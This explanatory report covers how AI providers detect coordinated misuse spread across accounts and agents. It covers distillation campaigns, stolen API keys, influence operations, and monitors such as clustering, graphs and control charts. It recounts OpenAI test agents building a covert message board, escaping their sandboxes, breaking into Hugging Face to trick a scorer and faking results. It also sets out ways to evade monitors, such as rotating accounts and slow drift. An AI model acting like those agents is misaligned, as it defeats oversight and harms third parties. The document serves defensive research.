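Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Any programmer who wanted to check the model's work might send one such request, but finding the same instruction in millions of requests is much stronger evidence of a coordinated campaign. A pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

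The June letter cited 28 million answers, while the September report cites over 151 million between May and July. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic told the senators about it, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Either way, the campaign ran for more than two months and continued after Anthropic identified it.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which has its own model, Kimi, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. This is harder to recognise because the customers were real people doing their own work, so their requests had no common template or subject. A search for similar texts might have found nothing unusual.

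Anthropic says it uses metadata to recognise accounts belonging to reseller networks, then tries to trace each network to an organisation. It doesn't say which metadata linked Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, although most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says DeepSeek also relayed customers' requests, selecting customers who used certain programming tools. Those tools can run a model as an agent over many steps, so some of the relayed traffic probably came from agents. But the agents belonged to unsuspecting customers and were not working together, so the only coordination was DeepSeek's decision to forward their requests.

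The relayed requests contained surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu and passwords for a Russian government database. The customers had meant to give this material to a Chinese company and probably didn't know that an American one had received it. Investigators who compare accounts may therefore read the secrets of people who never chose to use their company's service.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also exploited the separation between sessions. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text, so that a customer's software can continue the conversation. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. A monitor that checked only the new session might not detect that the reference came from another one. Starting with a model called Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked new accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation,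 a common technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

Some companies copy a model without having fraudulent accounts of their own that could be detected. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to save its customers' conversations. Anthropic can look for such resellers, but the people who use them may be ordinary customers who aren't involved in the copying.

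### Google's case and the US advisory

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a smaller case, in which someone sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain its full reasoning. The attacker instructed Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. In a single session, that instruction could come from someone who wanted to follow the reasoning in their own language. The wide range of questions suggested to Google that the attacker was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

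Google says that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't name the attacker in this case or say how long the campaign lasted, how many accounts took part or what linked them. A single account could send 100,000 prompts, so Google may not have needed to compare accounts.

The US government made its own accusations in September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies write that six Chinese companies had been copying American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. They say the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. The agencies recommend improving detection, subtly changing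 the answers that suspected copiers receive, and comparing records across organisations.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the advisory. A provider could check most of them one account at a time: constant use without idle periods, a new subscription that quickly reaches its limit, or a sudden change in identifying metadata. Only coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts requires comparing accounts. A legitimate company that runs automated software day and night can also show the other signs.

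The agencies' support is useful, but they probably relied partly on the AI companies' own records. Some details also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1.

### Stolen access

Some attackers avoid opening accounts by stealing other people's. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google reported in November 2026 that a botnet using leaked credentials had made millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. Even two million calls in a day would average 23 per second. In some such thefts, the victim's charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. The thieves resell the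 access through underground shops.

Google's description, as relayed by Help Net Security, omits the provider, the number of machines and accounts, the content of the calls and how the theft was discovered. The volume of calls or the size of the bill may have been enough to reveal it. The episode is good evidence that a botnet can use language models on a large scale, but not an example of detection by comparing accounts. The machines may have been sending requests without any agents involved.

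Thieves who drew less attention were able to use stolen API keys for longer. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic describes a criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

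Theft of this kind undermines the usual ways of linking accounts. The payment details belong to the victims, who may have nothing in common. Each account also mixes the owner's activity with the thief's, so a provider has to separate the two before it can match the thief's requests across accounts. Anthropic found both attackers but doesn't explain how.

### A propagandist with 29 accounts

Anthropic found that one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran an influence operation through 29 Claude accounts, rotating among them to avoid Anthropic's usage limits and detectors. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request invented political news in Bengali. Each batch had 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024, and attacked its opponents. The operator planned to turn them into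 videos for rural supporters who could not read well.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which is about 100 batches across 29 accounts. With only three or four batches each, one account's records would have looked like a brief experiment, while the records of all 29 together showed steady production. However, even a single batch contained invented accusations against real political groups, so a careful monitor that saw only one context might have flagged the first one.

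Anthropic doesn't say what linked the 29 accounts. The fixed format of the output may have helped link them, since Anthropic included it and the scripts among the indicators it shared with other companies. Anthropic calls the operation sustained but gives no dates. The videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, and Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Another script scheduled YouTube uploads at least a month ahead, so banning the Claude accounts would not by itself have stopped videos already in the queue.

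Other deceptions are harder to see in one conversation. One network of dating apps used Claude alongside other companies' models. The instructions Claude received read like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

A campaign can also look large to the public but small to the provider. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake news websites, which more than 300 accounts on X then promoted. Anthropic had no group of Claude accounts to compare, so it connected the websites through their shared hosting. It also noticed that they had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025.

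### What the companies count

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some, and the company's investigators found others. The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of attacks, since one operator may have dozens of accounts. Ordinary single-context monitors may have caught many of the 832.

The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says those in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Companies also can't report campaigns they missed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from the published cases, however many there are. A company that reports more cases than its competitors may have more attackers, have better detectors or be more willing to publish.

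Outside researchers helped find at least one of the published cases. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic's investigators then linked the account involved to a Russian influence organisation.

Finding a network does not always stop it. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a request about making a virus more dangerous had come from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The platform hid what the scientists were asking by using a service with "zero data retention", which means that the content of requests is not kept. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with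 the same arrangement, so Anthropic had little content to compare.

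## How can an operator notice that its own agents are acting together?

A company that runs its own agents knows who owns each account and can record what the agents do without being limited by customers' privacy settings. OpenAI had many such records in July 2026, but hundreds of its agents still worked together for days and broke into another company before OpenAI realised they were responsible.

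### A message board nobody had planned

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone in closed test environments. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass.

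In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI traces the group's origins to training runs in May. The agents installed software from a package store on OpenAI's internal network. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login. According to SC Media (2026), which reported on a talk by two OpenAI employees, the agents using the store as a message board were running different models and taking different evaluations.

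OpenAI cut off the first board in early July while repairing the store, but agents started new ones within days. These agents put their messages in folder names instead of in files, as earlier agents had done. The agents then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the software around their test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

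METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed count. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

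METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, so that they could trick the scorer. They divided up the job, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of those on the board while it was active. Others agreed to ruin their own chances of passing so that the rest could learn from the result. An investigator who saw only what one of these others did might have mistaken it for a failed test run.

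### Who noticed what

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this activity several times before they connected it to Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
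| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic made the package store fail, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the store offline and replaced it; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intruders | It cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
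| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity connected with the package store | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

At least two groups of OpenAI employees therefore knew about the board before the attack. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The security alerts were about scanning, an outage and account activity. None indicated that agents were acting as a group, and a single misbehaving evaluation could have caused each one.

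Monitoring individual agents contributed little because OpenAI had mostly not applied it to these tests. The company had switched off its usual filters for dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. It had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but had used them mainly on internal coding work.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that an automatic reviewer, run on some of the agents' sessions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. These claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By contrast, the helpers in Brown and colleagues' divided hacking exercise did not know the plan, so a monitor could not have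 found it in their reasoning.

But OpenAI ran these checks on sessions it already knew were part of the attack, and it doesn't say how often the same monitors flag harmless work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the account of who noticed what inside OpenAI comes only from OpenAI.

### Matching evidence from two companies

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from logs. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent had been cautiously mapping what it could do, not trying to break things. Hugging Face could study what happened on its own systems, but the agents' messages to one another were in OpenAI's package store.

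On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered its own role.

Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. Two unrelated intruders might have stolen the same login details, but they would be unlikely to also use the same storage account and OpenAI's internal package store.

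### Searching for the folder instead of the attack

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it still had to find out which agents had taken part. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Later it searched for the name of the shared folder, followed by the two letters that began the agents' messages. That search found 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July, more than four times as many.

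A search for attack steps can miss agents that gave advice, built tools or read the board without attacking anyone. The folder search also missed roughly 100 of the about 1,300 transcripts that the two searches found together. Some agents also communicated through outside services or other parts of the package store.

METR checked how complete the collection was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The investigators estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any operator that can see a shared channel can make the same check, even without a full list of the agents using it.

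The records had several gaps. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so METR had to reconstruct those times. Some activity was missing because the agents' test environments had reset. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer, although METR found only small, obvious examples. OpenAI had also erased the earlier board when it replaced the package store on 6 July.

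The amount of data was another obstacle. SC Media reports that OpenAI was using AI to search more than 7 billion log entries. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Figures based on its reading, such as the count of 700 attackers, are therefore less certain than the number of transcripts that mention the folder.

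### Drawing a graph of agents and resources

The folder search worked because investigators already knew which folder to look for. To find an unknown group, an operator can draw a graph in which each agent is a point and each resource, such as a file, folder, website or login, is also a point. A line connects each agent to every resource it used. Javed and Paxson drew a similar graph to link password-guessing machines to their targets.

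Suppose five agents leave these records:

| Agent | Task | Common software library | Data file for hacking task 1 | Unplanned folder | Outside storage account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spreadsheet | Used | | Wrote | |
| B | Hacking task 1 | Used | Used | Read and wrote | Used |
| C | Hacking task 1 | Used | Used | | |
| D | Hacking task 2 | Used | | Read | Used |
| E | Programming | Used | | | |

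The library links all five agents, but this isn't evidence of coordination because they all need it. The data file links B and C, which is unsurprising because they have the same task. When the operator excludes these two resources, the folder still links A, B and D, and the storage account also links B and D. The agents' tasks don't explain these links. Grouping agents by task would have put B with C and missed B's connection to A and D.

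With thousands of agents, nobody can judge every resource by hand. One solution is to give more weight to resources that few agents use, for example by scoring each one as log₁₀(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of agents and *n* the number that used the resource. Among 10,000 agents, a library that 9,000 use scores 0.05, a folder that 100 use scores 2 and an account that 10 use scores 3. But if agents used the folder as a message board, its score would fall as more of them joined, reaching 0.9 at 1,200 agents. The operator therefore also needs to check whether the agents' tasks gave them a reason to share the resource.

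The operator can also use the time of each action and whether the agent was reading or writing. Suppose A writes the address of the storage account in the folder at 10:00, D reads the message at 10:05, and D connects to the account at 10:20. This sequence is much stronger evidence that A influenced D than the fact that both opened the folder. The operator can see it only if the logs identify individual agents and have matching clocks. When all agents share one login, as OpenAI's did at first, a log that records only the login doesn't show which agent acted.

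An operator has particular reason not to treat similar behaviour as proof of coordination, because many of its agents are copies of one model and tend to have the same ideas. Some of OpenAI's agents looked for files on Hugging Face in May, and OpenAI has found no evidence that these visits were connected with the July break-in. METR describes two agents that each invented a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart, apparently without the second having seen the first. Another agent's transcript shows that it later copied the idea after opening an existing mailbox there.

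Sudden changes can show an operator where to look. About two days before the break-in, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents involved in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, even though the agents had many different tasks. An operator could have seen both changes by counting every hour how many agents used each unexpected folder or destination.

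OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, although such tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym (198 of 898). Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An operator with too many records to examine could therefore start with agents that have been stuck for a long time.

### Comparing logs without reading prompts

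Reading every agent's reasoning is expensive, and the text may contain confidential information. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) describes ALTEDA, a system designed to detect threats from groups of language-model agents and identify who is responsible. It uses synchronised application, network and system logs instead of the agents' prompts or responses.

In a case like OpenAI's, application logs could show which folders each agent opened, network logs could show where it connected, and system logs could show which programs it started. Synchronising these logs would put events in order, which was not possible from the OpenAI transcripts alone. Logs recorded outside an agent's test environment should be harder for the agent to fake. But they might not show why two agents opened the same folder, so someone may still have to read the agents' messages to avoid stopping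 honest work.

Tavakkoli and colleagues mention ALTEDA only as related work and report no detection or false-positive rates for it. Their description shows how such a system could be designed but is not evidence that the system works well.

Their own system builds graphs from even less information. It was designed for a website whose visitors may be dividing up the work of exploring it, and it links each visitor to the parts of the site they request. It then measures, among other things, how far visitors specialise and how evenly they cover the site together. An operator could calculate the same measures for its own agents, and would also know which task each one is supposed to be doing.

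### Control charts for groups of agents

Factories use control charts to notice when a process has changed. Staff plot a measurement over time and investigate when it leaves its usual range. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, May 2026) adapts this method to agents that learn from one another.

Their monitor repeatedly asks every agent the same questions and turns the answers into embeddings. It measures how much the answers differ between agents and over time, then reduces these differences to one number for the whole group at each step. It raises an alarm when

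|current number − average in the reference period| > *k* × standard deviation in the reference period.

A smaller *k* makes the alarm more sensitive.

Helm and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents running gpt-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed from time to time, and most agents could learn a new answer only by asking another agent. When the researchers used steps 100 to 300 as a fixed reference period, this ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms. When they used the most recent 200 steps instead, the false alarms largely stopped.

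They then made one agent turn hostile at step 400. It began giving a planted phrase instead of proper answers, eventually 75 per cent of the time. The moving chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent reached that level within 10 steps, but the group's number mostly stayed within the limits when it took 800. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy, which partly recovered after the fast attack.

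The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times for each kind of attack, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. With *k* set to 5, the chart raised alarms hardly more often during the slow attack than with no attack.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an attacker moves the group's number by 0.005 standard deviations per step. After 800 steps it has moved by 4 standard deviations, and a fixed chart with *k* = 3 would raise an alarm at about 84 per cent of steps. But the average of the last 200 steps lags by only about 100 steps, so the moving chart measures a difference of 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 standard deviations. Its chance of an alarm at each step rises only from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 220.

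A cumulative-sum test that takes its expected value from recent data has the same weakness, because the attack gradually shifts that value. Helm and colleagues suggest running both tests, since a schedule that evades one may not evade the other. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough hostile agents acting slowly enough can move the group a limited distance without noticeably raising the chance of an alarm. One of those assumptions is that successive readings are independent, which was not true even in their own simulation. They also suspect, but haven't proved, that no monitor can catch every slow attack without also flagging some honest learning.

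An operator can avoid part of this problem if it knows that a certain behavior should never happen. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to exchange any messages during these tests, so the expected number was zero and would not drift. Choosing a limit is harder when agents are allowed to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training encouraged them to improvise their own channels.

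An operator that tracks only the overall rate of unauthorised communication between its agents can miss a rise in serious cases. In one of the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

Helm and colleagues' chart might also have missed the message board, because agents can answer a monitor's questions normally while cooperating elsewhere. The chart doesn't identify which agent caused a change, and the researchers did not test it on hostile agents that coordinate. They also analysed each simulation after it had finished, using data from every step, so live monitoring would require a modified version of the method.

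### What OpenAI has changed

By 26 August 2026, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for deception, data theft and attempts to bypass security, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

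OpenAI is introducing a common standard for monitoring accounts and networks across its research systems. It is also installing more sensors on individual machines and adding decoys that should expose intruders. New tools will let staff stop all evaluations of a certain type, or all agents of a certain kind, at once. On 27 June the responders found the board but let the run continue. OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

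These measures should make it more likely that someone notices an agent writing about a secret message board and acts on the warning. They depend heavily on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. METR found that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning. Later models might disguise both. OpenAI doesn't describe a monitor that routinely compares agents' sessions, so it is unclear whether the company would detect a group of agents if each one's session looked normal.

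## How does a monitor that compares accounts work, and how well?

When a new request arrives, a provider has to decide which earlier requests to compare it with. Requests from the same account are the easiest to find. To compare accounts, the provider has to pick out a few related requests from everything its customers have sent, quickly enough that it can still refuse the new one.

### Keeping a history for each user

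*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) tested monitors that keep a history for each user. The researchers collected 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, and had a weaker model divide each one into parts that looked harmless. They also divided questions that models answer freely, and the monitor had to tell which parts came from which kind of question.

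Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text, read the parts one at a time and did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Training the model on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then had the monitor judge users instead of single prompts. They first gave it each user's latest prompts, fewer than 100 at a time. This worked when about half of the prompts were harmful, but a busy user's ordinary questions soon pushed the harmful ones out of this set. So the researchers kept the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, however old they were, and had a model classify the user based on those.

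Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, 20 of them harmful. The latest 30 would contain 1.5 harmful prompts on average. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.76 means that harmful prompts score about one standard deviation higher than harmless ones. The 30 highest-scoring prompts would then include about six harmful ones, four times as many as the latest 30, though most of the classifier's input would still be harmless.

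With this history, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama-Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created the users by drawing 10 to 400 prompts at random, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle real people's habits. False positives still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

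The method requires the provider to know which requests come from the same person, so the researchers assume that each person keeps the same account. They argue that switching accounts takes money and effort, especially if the provider verifies identities or payments, and may itself create suspicious patterns. But some attackers evidently accept these drawbacks, as the reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts did. If every piece of a task comes from a new account, each history contains only one request and the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

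### Grouping requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 groups requests by their content, whoever sent them. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A single-context monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It puts the request in the nearest cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
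4. It adds the request and its score to the cluster's list of suspicious requests, removes duplicates and sorts the list by score.
5. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second monitor reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes through.

In step 3, the system measures the closeness of two embeddings by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding up the results. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a closeness of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have a closeness of 0. The system also merges two clusters if requests repeatedly fit both.

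A cluster has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to more than a set limit and each of them exceeds a minimum. Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more. It calls the second monitor when a cluster's three highest scores total more than 1.2 and each is above 0.3. Three accounts send requests that score 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5. None is close to an outright refusal, but they total 1.25, so the second monitor reads all three. Without the minimum, one request scoring 0.75 and two fairly innocent ones scoring 0.25 would have the same effect. (These limits are invented; Brown and colleagues tuned theirs on separate data.)

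The second monitor's instructions require it to work out first whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Attack steps that recur in different sessions are strong evidence of organised misuse, and repetition within one session is weaker evidence. A mention of software vulnerabilities is not enough for a refusal. The monitor must ignore any instructions in the requests it reads.

Six people who could see the scores and clusters spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, and Brown and colleagues used the findings to improve it. The final version checks several nearby clusters instead of only the nearest, because related requests aren't always placed in the same cluster.

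### Why clusters save work

Suppose each embedding has 1,000 numbers and the provider has stored 100,000 records. Comparing a new request with every record takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million multiplications. If the provider has sorted the records into 1,000 clusters, comparing the request with only the cluster centres takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million. Regrouping all the records from scratch would be far slower, because 100,000 records make about 5 billion pairs and comparing them all would take about 5 trillion multiplications.

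The saving depends on the number of clusters staying small. If the same records were varied enough to form 10,000 clusters, each new request would need 10 million multiplications. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the system's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

Multiplication takes little computation compared with running a language model, which the system does at least once per request to produce the first score. The second monitor adds a delay, but only for the few requests that reach it. Brown and colleagues report that about 99 per cent of requests took hardly longer than they would have with the single-context monitor alone. If the other 1 per cent all waited for the second monitor, it would delay 10,000 requests in every million.

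A provider might instead give one model the entire log and ask it to look for attacks, since some models can now read a million tokens (short pieces of text) or more at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this approach with one that keeps only the 50 most suspicious fragments. It used two sets of 54 scenarios, and the second set included attacks rewritten so that no single session revealed them. The logs fitted easily within the limit of the model that read them whole, but its detection rate on the second set was only about half its rate on the first. The rate also fell by about half for a model that judged one session at a time, while the approach that kept 50 fragments maintained its detection rate.

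The short list works on the same principle as the 30 prompts per user and the sorted lists in each cluster. A model seems to find a pattern more reliably in a few well-chosen fragments than in all the material at once. Azarafrooz, who works for a company that sells AI security, used only Claude models and did not try to improve their instructions. He describes the test as a first look at which designs are feasible.

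### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues reused their divided hacking exercise to test the clustering monitor. They inserted the helpers' conversations at random among records of harmless coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation. In one case, they mixed 272 attack conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. All the monitors ran on gpt-4.1-mini, so the clustering monitor's advantage did not come from a stronger model.

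| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation and a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent, the clustering monitor detected 10.8 percentage points more campaigns than the single-context monitor. To detect 85 per cent of campaigns, it had to refuse fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the single-context monitor did. But the 10.8-point gap amounts to only about five of 50 tasks. Repeating the test with new harmless traffic doesn't add new attacks, so a different set of tasks might well produce a larger or smaller gap.

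The single-context monitor did much better here than in Brown and colleagues' earlier comparison, where it caught about 20 per cent of the distributed attacks. That comparison used a small set of especially difficult exercises, so the two results can't be compared directly.

A campaign counts as detected if the monitor refuses even one of its conversations. Suppose a campaign consists of ten conversations, and the monitor has a 7.7 per cent chance of refusing each one. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.923¹⁰, or about 55 per cent. A monitor can therefore detect more than half of campaigns while letting over 92 per cent of their conversations through. One refusal doesn't stop a campaign, because the attacker can continue from the other accounts. A clustering monitor at least gives the provider a list of related accounts to investigate.

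Detection was harder when harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by more. With 10 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the clustering monitor detected 81 to 87 per cent of campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 2.4 to 3.1 per cent. With 100, detecting 85 per cent meant a false-positive rate of 4.30 per cent, probably because more harmless requests resemble pieces of the attack by chance and can displace them from a cluster's list. Brown and colleagues also write that the advantage over the single-context monitor narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, so its results could be worse than any in the table.

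The adversarial testing produced some evidence that the monitor used information from other accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas within a single conversation the rate rose at first and then levelled off. The same was true of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. Attackers tend to try variations of a jailbreak from different accounts, and the monitor could compare the variations. Comparing accounts may therefore make even single-prompt attacks easier to detect.

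### Detecting an attack in time

A late alarm may be useless, since nobody can take back stolen data. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker took before the first refusal, or all the steps if the monitor missed the campaign. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the count was 25.4 steps for the clustering monitor and 37.2 for the single-context monitor. These figures are apparently the 99th percentile, so they describe the slowest detections and the misses.

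The difference in speed is about 32 per cent, but the clustering monitor also detected more campaigns at this setting (85.0 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for the single-context monitor). Some of the apparent gain in speed may therefore come from missing fewer long campaigns. The comparison doesn't show how much sooner the clustering monitor detects campaigns that both monitors catch.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured timing more strictly, but only for monitors that read a single conversation. It marked the message in which an agent first committed to something harmful and the message in which it carried out the attacker's goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell between the two. In one example, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message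 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 conversations. The monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks, which suggests that they could recognise nearly all of these attacks. But every monitor was poor at timing its first alarm. For half of the divided tasks, an alarm counted only if it came within a window of about ten messages or fewer.

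Timing is even harder to judge when the attack involves several accounts. The harm may occur when the attacker combines the answers, which the provider can't see. The provider can count the answers it has supplied, but it may not know how many the attacker needs.

### The cost of false alarms

At a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent, a provider with one million harmless conversations would wrongly refuse at least one request in each of 14,700 conversations. To compare this with the benefit, suppose the same traffic also contains 1,000 campaigns of ten conversations each, so that harmless conversations outnumber campaign conversations by 100 to 1, as in the test.

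| Monitor and false-positive rate | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns detected | Harmless conversations refused per campaign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-context, 1.47% | 14,700 | 550 | 27 |
| Clustering, 1.47% | 14,700 | 658 | 22 |
| Clustering, 4.30% | 43,000 | 850 | 51 |
| Single-context, 9.01% | 90,100 | 850 | 106 |

The clustering monitor affects more harmless conversations per campaign caught as its detection rate rises. Raising the rate from 65.8 to 85.0 per cent catches 192 more campaigns but affects 28,300 more harmless conversations, or 147 for each additional campaign.

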